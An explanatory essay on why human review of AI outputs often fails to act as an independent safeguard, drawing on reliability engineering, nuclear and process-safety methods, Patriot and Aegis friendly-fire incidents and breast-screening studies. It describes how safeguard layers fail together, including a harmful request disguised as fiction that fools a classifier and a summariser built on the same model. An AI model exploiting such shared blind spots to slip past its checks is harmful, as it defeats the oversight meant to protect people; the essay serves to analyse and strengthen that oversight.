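# When human reviewers rely on AI: the hidden dependency between human and automated safeguards

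## Why a human check may not count as a second safeguard

Companies that build or deploy AI systems usually use several checks, some automated and some human, to stop dangerous requests and harmful outputs. Each check is a safeguard layer, meant to stop harms that the others miss. When a company argues that its system is safe enough to use, it commonly counts human review as a layer separate from the automated ones. But reviewers now often work from flags, summaries and recommendations that AI systems produce, so an AI error can mislead the reviewer who was meant to catch it.

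Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and wants to stop people from using it to plan attacks. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, scores every request. It blocks those that are plainly harmful, allows those that are plainly harmless and passes the doubtful ones to a second model, which summarizes each conversation in a paragraph. A human reviewer reads the summary and decides whether to allow the request. The company nominally has an automated safeguard and a human one. How much the human one adds depends on how often the reviewer catches the requests that the classifier got wrong, which may differ a good deal from how often the reviewer catches harmful requests in general.

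### The AND gate and the assumption behind it

Engineers draw arrangements like this as a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur before the accident can. Suppose for the moment that the reviewer looks at every request. A harmful request then gets through only if the classifier misses it and the reviewer misses it too:

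P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the classifier has failed)

The last term is the conditional failure probability. Analysts often substitute the reviewer's ordinary failure rate for it, which is valid only if the two layers are independent. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) defines two events as independent if the probability of one is the same whether or not the other has occurred.

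Suppose the classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful requests and the reviewer misses 1 in 10. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the classifier misses 100. If the two layers are independent, the reviewer misses 10 of those 100, and the system fails on 1 request in 1,000. But if the reviewer misses 55 of the 100, the system fails on 5.5 in 1,000. The dependence factor is the true failure rate divided by the rate calculated by assuming independence, which here is 5.5. A factor of 1 means the layers are independent. In this example the factor cannot exceed 10, because at 10 the reviewer misses everything the classifier missed and adds no protection.

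The reviewer's average miss rate would not reveal the problem. A 10% miss rate over 10,000 harmful requests means 1,000 misses. If 55 of them fall among the 100 requests that the classifier missed, the other 945 fall among the 9,900 that it caught, a rate of about 9.5%. A company that tested its reviewer on a general sample would find the 10% it expected and could go on claiming a tenfold reduction in risk, when the reviewer actually reduces the classifier's misses by only 45%, from 100 to 55.

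Swain and Guttmann considered one person who does a task and another, equally reliable, who checks it. If the two were independent, the chance of an error getting past both would be the square of the individual error rate, but they called such independence "most unusual". Littlewood (1996) made a similar point about machines in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, writing that the assumption of complete independence between duplicated components is "rarely (probably never) justified".

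### Three routes to dependence

Shared difficulty means that two checks can fail together, even without any contact between them, because the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood's illustration is an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, only one of which has to start. If each pump fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². But when one pump fails, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of this type, so the other is likelier than usual to fail too. The true probability that both fail therefore lies between p² and p, depending on how much conditions vary. In the worst case, every pump fails in one environment out of ten and none fails in the other nine, so the spare pump adds no protection.

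The same reasoning applies to software, where some inputs are harder to program for than others. Littlewood cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of a program, in which many versions turned out to share faults. Reliability researchers later extended the idea to a person and a machine reading the same breast X-rays. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for a machine that introduces flaws and a verifier, human or automated, that looks for them. Let b(x) be the chance that the machine goes wrong on case x, and t(x) the chance that the verifier misses the flaw. Averaged over all cases, the probability that a flaw escapes is

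E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first part is the product we would get under independence. The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same cases.

A reviewer who has never seen the classifier's output can still tend to miss the same requests. Suppose that 1 harmful request in 10 uses veiled language. The classifier misses 10% of the veiled requests and none of the plain ones, which is 1% of all harmful requests. The reviewer misses 55% of the veiled requests and 5% of the plain ones, which is 10% of all harmful requests. Every request that the classifier misses is veiled, and the reviewer misses 55% of those. Dividing that 55% by the reviewer's overall miss rate of 10% gives the same dependence factor of 5.5.

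Influence is a different kind of dependence, in which the machine's output changes the person's judgement. Suppose the reviewer sees the classifier's verdict, accepts it without checking half the time, and otherwise works as before, with a miss rate of 10%. On requests that the classifier wrongly passed, the reviewer fails 55% of the time: 50% by accepting the verdict and 5% by ordinary error. On requests that the classifier rightly flagged, the reviewer's miss rate drops to 5%. The overall miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, and a manager could reasonably report that the tool has made the reviewer better. An analyst who multiplied this improved average by the classifier's 1% miss rate would get 0.55 failures in 1,000. The true figure is still 5.5 in 1,000, so the dependence factor has risen to 10.

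In the chatbot company's actual pipeline, the dependency comes from filtering, because the reviewer sees only what a model has selected. If the classifier confidently scores a harmful request as harmless, the request never reaches the queue and the reviewer is certain to miss it. If half of the classifier's misses are of this kind, and the reviewer fails on 10% of the rest, the reviewer's probability of failing when the classifier has failed is again 55%. Requests the reviewer never sees account for 50 of those 55 percentage points. Training the reviewer better would not reduce those 50 points, and neither would hiding the classifier's verdict, though that is a sensible step when the verdict influences the reviewer.

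Filtering can also happen within a case, when a model summarises the material for the reviewer. Swain and Guttmann describe a taxpayer who gives records to a firm that prepares tax returns. The firm cannot detect a false but believable list of expenses, because it works entirely from what the taxpayer provided. If the taxpayer also works out the return separately, though, the arithmetic in the two returns can be independent. A reviewer who reads a summary is in much the same position as the firm. The reviewer may notice that the summary contradicts itself, or disagree with its conclusion, but cannot see a sentence that the model left out. The same two layers can therefore be nearly independent for one kind of error and completely dependent for another, and a single failure rate for "human review" hides the difference.

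#### When both layers run on the same model

The company may also have built its classifier and its summarising tool on the same underlying model, so both can make the same mistake. Suppose a user hides a request for help planning an attack in a short story. The classifier labels it as fiction, and the summarising tool describes it as a creative-writing exercise. The reviewer sees what look like two independent assessments that agree, but both come from the same model's error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail from one shared cause.

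Ghanem applies this argument to software pipelines in which one model writes the code and the same model, or a close relative, inspects it. A model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to produce, because it rates them as unlikely to be wrong. Buying the two tools from different vendors only partly solves this, since vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on a common base model. Different AI models do show correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same items, often with the same wrong answer. Ghanem cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues that compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors were independent.

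This evidence concerns models checking models. It does not measure how well a person judges a case after reading a summary by a model that has already misjudged it. Ghanem hypothesizes that models which write, defend and test the same software will fail together. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough that a company with such a pipeline should have to show that it is absent.

### Automation bias

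Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is the best-known form of influence. The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s. In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better on the monitoring task.

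Participants who had the computer aid made two kinds of mistake. They made omission errors, missing events because the aid did not flag them. They also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Omission and commission errors can both occur in the chatbot pipeline. A reviewer makes an omission error when they have the full conversation open, see no highlighted passage and move on past the dangerous one. This differs from filtering because the evidence was on the screen. A reviewer makes a commission error when the tool recommends "allow" and they allow a request that the text plainly shows they should refuse. They can also make one by banning an innocent customer on the tool's recommendation. A fault tree for missed attacks does not include that harm, so a company that looks only at the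 tree will overlook it.

Ghanem, summarising a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a current concern but says the evidence that AI tools encourage it is early. Ghanem also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output.

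### Five levels of dependence in nuclear safety

Safety engineers had rules for unreliable second checks long before anyone applied them to AI. At Sandia National Laboratories, Swain and Guttmann wrote a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP starts with a person's error rate on a task considered in isolation. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the preceding task. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing the current task if the preceding one failed.

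The table takes its formulas from *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), which reproduces them from the 1983 edition. The last column adds a first layer that, like the classifier, misses 1 case in 100.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed | At p = 0.1 | Both fail, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
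| Zero | p | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.229 | 2.29 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

If the checks were independent, there would be 1 failure per 1,000 here, so the last column is also the dependence factor. The 55% in the worked example is THERP's "high" dependence level at p = 0.1.

Yang and Park show that all five formulas have the same form, a + (1 − a)p. One can read a as the share of cases in which the second check is certain to fail along with the first. In the rest, it fails at its ordinary rate, p. The share a rises from 0 for zero dependence to 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The reviewer who accepts half of the classifier's verdicts unread fits the formula exactly, with a = 1/2.

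The formulas imply that hiring better reviewers helps little when dependence is high. Replacing a reviewer who misses 1 case in 10 with one who misses 1 in 1,000 lowers the conditional failure probability only from 55% to about 50%. The safety argument also relies more heavily on independence as the reviewer's individual miss rate falls. For the better reviewer, an analyst who assumes independence would understate the conditional failure probability by a factor of about 500 under high dependence, and about 50 even under low dependence.

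To choose a level of dependence, Swain and Guttmann tell the analyst to consider how close the tasks are in time and space, how closely their functions connect, and how similar the people are in training and status. An analyst unsure between two levels should choose the higher. In their tax form example, checking a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction has a high level of dependence. Adding in the opposite direction reduces it to low, and waiting a day and starting afresh makes the arithmetic practically independent. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, however, they would still assign high or complete dependence after a day's wait, because the reader will probably misread it the same way again. A vaguely worded content policy could likewise lead a classifier trained to follow it and a reviewer applying it to make the same mistakes.

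The numbers deserve less confidence than the idea. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values. They had tried more evenly spaced values of roughly 25%, 50% and 75% for the intermediate levels, but dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large to be believable. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the replacement values unchanged for more than four decades, although those values never had a documented technical basis.

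Yang and Park tried to estimate a themselves, using data from student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of successive actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level. This is weak evidence that the lower levels are too optimistic. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, every pair listed had at least one joint failure, and the researchers had to assume the basic error rate.

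These studies also differ from the chatbot company's case because neither tested a person whose task follows a machine's. Swain and Guttmann wrote mainly about one person doing successive tasks, and the students' data are of the same kind. The company can use the five levels to see how much a risk estimate changes when independence fails, but it can't use them to determine which level applies to its own reviewer. Swain and Guttmann wanted analysts to use real data instead of the formulas wherever such data exist.

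### When an operator's response to an alarm earns no credit

Oil and chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a hazard has enough barriers. The analyst multiplies the expected frequency of the triggering event by the failure probability of each barrier. This calculation is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

A petrol tank's control system, for example, reads the level from a gauge and should stop the flow when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks, the flow continues. If the high-level alarm uses the same gauge, it fails too, and even an attentive operator gets no warning to stop the flow.

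*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), from Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, divides an alarm function into four elements: the sensor, the annunciator that displays or sounds the alarm, the operator, and the final element, such as a valve, that makes the situation safe. To be completely independent, all four must differ from the elements used by other layers of protection and from whatever started the trouble. If any of them does not, the analyst should leave the alarm out of a simple layer-of-protection analysis. An analyst who wants partial credit for the alarm has to justify it with a more detailed model, such as a fault tree of the actual arrangement. There must also be a way to carry out the function without the failed component, and an operator with the knowledge, time and training to use it.

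Site operators have used the 2009 report for detailed risk calculations on overfilled petrol tanks, according to CDOIF's *PSLG Other Products in Scope* (2025), a guideline from a joint forum of the British chemical and fuel industries, unions and regulators.

Even if an ordinary alarm has four separate elements, the Group does not allow anyone to claim a failure probability below 0.1, and the minimum is higher if the operator is under time pressure. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, sets the same limit. Anyone who claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk must treat the alarm and the operator as a formal safety system, under a stricter standard. The reviewer in the worked example, who misses 1 case in 10, already matches the best performance that may be claimed for an ordinary alarm response.

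The Group is similarly cautious about one person checking another. At its "complete" level of dependency, the analyst has no justifiable reason to think that the checker would notice what the first person missed. When in doubt, the analyst should claim no risk reduction from checking. The Group also warns that a person who knows a checker will follow may take less care over the original task, which is the reverse of automation bias. An AI developer could likewise settle for a laxer classifier because a human will look at the doubtful cases.

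In a presentation on the method, the regulator's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) said it was "problematic" to implement and demonstrate the independence of operators. One limitation it listed was that operators both run the process and carry out tasks meant to reduce its risks.

In the chatbot pipeline, the reviewer sees requests through the classifier and the summarising model. If the classifier misjudges a request and the reviewer depends on its selection, or on a summary from the same model, the reviewer is like an alarm connected to the gauge that has failed. Under the Group's simplest approach, the company would enter 1 failure in 100 in its risk estimate and claim no credit for the reviewer. This is deliberately pessimistic, because the reviewer in the worked example stops 45 of the 100 requests that the classifier missed. To claim credit for those 45, the company would have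 to show that harmful requests reach the reviewer by a path the classifier does not control, and that the reviewer has the access and time to read the original conversation.

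## Patriot missile crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system whose computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, soldiers mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. The official inquiries explain why nobody caught the mistake, but they explain the Tornado case much better than the F/A-18 case.

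The batteries were mainly there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The Tornado

The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

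The crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, in line with their rules of engagement, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

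IFF works in several modes. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board thought this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

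The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace held at battalion headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The Board believed that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

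### What the computer and the crew shared

| Evidence | Computer's classification | Crew's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flight profile | Met the broad missile criteria | Reached the crew as a missile symbol |
| Mode 4 reply | Its absence counted towards "missile" | Its absence appeared to confirm "missile" |
| Mode 1 reply | Unavailable, because the battery had no codes | Unavailable for the same reason |
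| Wider air picture | No direct data link | Available only by radio relay |

The silent IFF was a common-cause failure because it both helped the Tornado meet the computer's criteria for a missile and removed the crew's best reason to doubt the result. The computer had already used the missing reply to produce the missile symbol, but a soldier who saw the symbol and then the missing reply could reasonably have thought that two separate pieces of evidence agreed. The check resembled Swain and Guttmann's example of adding a column of figures twice in the same direction.

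Time pressure, training and doctrine also contributed. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore probably have helped even a crew with no independent information.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Such training creates dependence through influence. A more sceptical crew would still have seen the same symbol and received no reply from the Tornado, although a crew briefed on the actual Iraqi threat might have hesitated. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on this evidence, so following them correctly did not protect the Tornado.

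The official US and British accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed eight contributing factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

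### The F/A-18

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a US Central Command summary. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident. The command centre ordered the batteries to fire two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

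Three sites agreed, but not independently. The batteries used the same type of system, like Littlewood's two pumps, and the command centre was working from a battery's report. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, also reports that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks. If that happened here, the second radar may have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm.

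That explanation is not settled. Central Command's summary gave no reason for the misidentification, and these accounts do not establish what the jet's IFF returned or how long the operators had. By then, Breaking Defense reports, the Army had introduced safety measures intended to put humans firmly in control, but such measures offer little protection if everyone involved is looking at the same false track.

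### How often crews caught the computer's mistakes

In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 and considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for these conditions. It would have suited a heavy missile attack better.

Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, even a low error rate could make a large share of the system's missile reports false. Suppose the system wrongly classifies 1 friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired whenever the system reported a missile would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

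Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which shot down allied aircraft, so about 18% of the launches were mistakes. To calculate the crews' conditional failure probability, meaning the chance that they fired when the system misclassified a friendly aircraft, an analyst would also need to know how often they held fire after such an error. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not include that count.

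The Patriot system probably made other misclassifications. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter, Riggs, who said that Patriot screens sometimes showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. He also described a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, running into a command post and shouting at the operators not to shoot. *Machine Failing* adds that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often. We can't tell from the two shootdowns whether the crews rejected many false targets or the system corrected itself before they had to decide.

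The Defense Science Board and *Machine Failing* both point out that the weaknesses were known. Mode 4 had performed poorly in training exercises. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the problem or include it in operator training.

The Board and *Machine Failing* disagree about how much more human control would help. The Board recommended it, along with repairs to Mode 4 and better sharing of information between systems. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the classification, and traces the accidents to software developers who consulted soldiers too late. Its argument is persuasive for the Tornado, where a crew with more authority would still have lacked a second source of information. A satellite radio link between battalion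 command centres and higher headquarters, one of the changes described in the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), addresses that gap.

### The comparison with Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for warships, to show how an organisation's rules affect automation bias. Both systems offer similar modes. Operators can identify every track themselves, let the computer identify tracks, have it pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire unless someone stops it.

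The Army and Navy gave their operators different instructions. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said training favoured rote drills over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also includes a warning that IFF equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the system's decisions, whereas the Navy's favoured human ones.

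The contrast is weaker in an emergency. Under the Navy manual, if a contact does not answer an IFF query, sailors should send as many air units as possible to look at it, which would provide a separate source of evidence. But if time is short, they should assume the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew drew the same conclusion from the Tornado's failure to reply.

The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew mistakenly reported it as military and descending.

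*Machine Failing* gives a possible explanation that puts more of the blame on the system. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received the landing aircraft's altitude. It is therefore disputed whether Aegis "worked correctly" and whether the case is an example of purely human error.

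Even without this dispute, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the operators' rules. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The Patriot crew had one minute, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The comparison relies on manuals from 1987 to 2002, which record official instructions that crews may not have followed. The paper also has no count of how often each service's crews correctly overrode the machine. It does show that similar technology can be operated under very different rules, and that accidents happened under both sets.

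A more recent accident weakens the case that the Navy's rules prevent this kind of failure. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both crews survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthis. The IFF system had failed several times during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down.

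Other sources of information were also failing. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports repeated outages in Link 16, the network that connects ships and aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew had the two jets tagged as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. As with the Tornado, the people deciding whether to fire did not realise that missing information might mean broken equipment.

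The faulty IFF was only part of the explanation. Investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor integration in training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and does not mention the IFF.

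In March 2026 CENTCOM announced another friendly-fire incident, in Kuwait, involving three US F-15s. The cause was still unexplained when the incident was first reported. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* said most accounts blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

### Human approval of targets that AI recommends

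Patriot and Aegis crews decide whether to fire at objects that seem to threaten them. Armed forces now also use AI to recommend targets for attack, which a person then approves, but there is much less public evidence about these decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the United States has adopted AI-enabled decision-support systems in its war against Iran. Their study tests how US Military Academy cadets, who are future officers, respond to a machine's advice, looking for automation bias and for the opposite tendency, an aversion to algorithms. An experiment on cadets can't measure how many wrong targets officers approved in an actual war.

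ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Tornado case partly supports this, because the crew had to work with criteria that others had programmed. But the missing IFF codes and communications equipment were deployment failures, which certifying the design would not have prevented.

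The best-known allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that officers had spent as little as 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

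These accounts conflict on whether the person approving a strike used evidence from outside the system. A 20-second approval leaves little time to find any, so the allegation, if true, is a strong reason to doubt that the approval was an independent check. But it would not show how many wrong recommendations the officers rejected. Estimating that would require a record of the recommendations and decisions, and reliable evidence of who the targets were.

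## Breast X-ray readers and the first reliability model of human plus machine

The military cases lack data on how often people rejected the machine's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in breast screening, because a biopsy or a later X-ray usually settles whether a patient had cancer. They can count how many of the cancers missed by a computer the human reader missed too. In 2003 a group at City University in London published a reliability model for a reader and a computer working together, the first case study of its kind that they knew of. They spent the next ten years testing its ideas on data from a British trial.

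### Computer-aided detection

A reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines X-ray films of both breasts and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a digitised copy of the films and marks areas that might be cancerous, so that the reader does not overlook them. The reader still judges whether a marked area justifies a recall. The designers did not intend the lack of a mark as evidence that an area is healthy.

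The City group studied a product called R2 ImageChecker. Earlier evaluations had found that it marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of about two marks on each patient's films. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, so nearly all of these marks are false alarms.

The software fails when it leaves a cancer unmarked, even if it marks something else on the same films. The reader fails by not recalling a patient who has cancer. Both failures can happen without a software bug or a careless reader, because some cancers barely show on the film.

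In the chatbot example, a harmful request got through only if both layers failed, but here a cancer can be missed even when the software marks it correctly, because the reader may dismiss the mark. The system therefore misses a cancer whenever the reader does, and the software helps only by making the reader less likely to miss it.

### The procedure the designers intended

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) begins with the procedure that best fits the software's purpose. The reader searches the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and goes back to any marked area they had passed over. The researchers called this "parallel detection" because the search succeeds if either the reader notices the cancer or the software marks it. The reader must then classify the area correctly without help.

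P(cancer missed) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

Suppose the software overlooks 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and the reader misjudges 10% of the cancers that come to their attention. Without the software, the reader would miss 28% of cancers. With it, if the two searches were independent, both would overlook 2%, and the total share missed would fall to 11.8%.

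The searches are unlikely to be independent, since some cancers are hard for both to find. A covariance term corrects for this:

P(both overlook it) = P(software overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

This has the same form as Ghanem's formula for flaws that escape a verifier. If the covariance were 5 percentage points, the reader and the software would overlook the same 7% of cancers, and the reader would miss 16.3% in total. The covariance can also be negative if the software is particularly good at finding the cancers readers overlook. Such software would be more useful than its average performance suggests.

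In this model, all the dependence between the reader's errors and the software's comes from cases that are hard for both. Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers would fit the model. Readers may not search and classify in separate steps, which makes the error rate for each step hard to measure. Nothing physically prevents a reader from looking at the software's marks first. A reader may also judge an area differently depending on whether they noticed it themselves or the software marked it.

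### A model that allows for influence

The researchers therefore proposed a "sequential" model, in which the software processes the films and the reader then considers the films and its marks together. Let Mf mean that the machine fails on a cancer, Ms that it succeeds, and Hf that the human fails. The vertical bar means "given".

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

P(Hf|Mf), the conditional failure probability, is the reader's chance of missing a cancer that the software failed to mark. If it equals P(Hf|Ms), the chance of missing a cancer that the software marked, the reader does equally well on average whether or not the software succeeds.

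Some cancers are harder than others, so the researchers group them into classes, x, whose members are about equally hard for the reader and for the software. They work out the reader's failure rate in each class and weight it by p(x), the share of cancers that belong to the class:

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf|Ms, x) × P(Ms|x) + P(Hf|Mf, x) × P(Mf|x)]

With this version, an analyst can apply failure rates from a trial to a clinic that sees a different mix of cancers. The analyst has to assume that the rates within each class stay the same, but they may change if, for example, readers grow complacent or get better at spotting the software's errors.

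The model's most useful quantity is the difference between the reader's two conditional failure rates within a class:

t(x) = P(Hf|Mf, x) − P(Hf|Ms, x)

In Ghanem's formula t(x) stood for the verifier's miss rate, whereas here it is the gap between two miss rates. If t(x) is 0, the reader does equally well with or without a correct mark on the cancer. If it is 1, the reader is right exactly when the software is right. Strigini and colleagues use it to rewrite the reader's overall failure rate:

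P(Hf) = E[P(Hf|Ms, x)] + E[P(Mf|x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(P(Mf|x), t(x))

The first term is the rate at which the reader would miss cancers if the software never failed. Better software cannot reduce the miss rate below this level unless the reader's behaviour also changes. The second term adds the average increase in the miss rate due to the software's failures. The covariance increases the miss rate further if the software fails most often on the cancers where its failures make the most difference to the reader.

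### Easy and difficult cancers

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with realistic numbers that do not describe any real product. The t(x) row follows from the two rows above it.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails after the software succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader fails after the software fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
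| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Averaged over this mix, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader using the same software would miss 23.5%.

Suppose the designers can make the software fail one-tenth as often, but only on one class of cancer. Improving it on difficult cancers would lower the reader's miss rate from 0.189 to 0.171, while improving it on easy cancers would lower the rate only to 0.187. This is true even though the software would avoid more failures if it improved on the easy cancers, about 57 per 1,000 cancers compared with 37, because easy cancers are so common.

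The reason is that t(x) differs between easy and difficult cancers. The reader usually finds an easy cancer even when the software doesn't mark it, so preventing 57 software failures on easy cancers prevents only about two missed cancers. Preventing 37 failures on difficult cancers prevents about 18. A developer who chose the design with the higher software detection rate would therefore choose the one that prevents fewer missed cancers.

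In the three-part equation, the miss rate of 0.189 is the sum of 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014. The reader would miss 16.6% of cancers even with perfect software. An analyst who knew only the average software failure rate and the average t(x) would leave out the 0.014 and predict a miss rate of 0.175.

Strigini and colleagues did not calculate a dependence factor, but it can be calculated from the same table. Out of 1,000 cancers, the software misses 104, of which 63 are easy and 41 difficult. The reader also misses about 11 of those easy cancers and 37 of the difficult ones, so both miss about 48, a probability of 0.048. If the two failed independently, the probability would be their overall failure rates multiplied together, 0.104 × 0.189, or only 0.020. The dependence factor is about 2.5. The reader misses 19% of all cancers but 46% of those the software misses.

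Some of this dependence comes from the split into easy and difficult cancers. If t(x) were 0 in both classes, and the reader's overall miss rate in each class stayed the same, the reader and the machine would still both miss about 34 cancers in 1,000, a factor of 1.7. The rest of the factor comes from t(x), which is harder to interpret.

### When shared difficulty looks like influence

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t(x) may not mean that readers depend on the marks, because a class of cancers that looks uniform to the researchers may contain both easier and harder ones.

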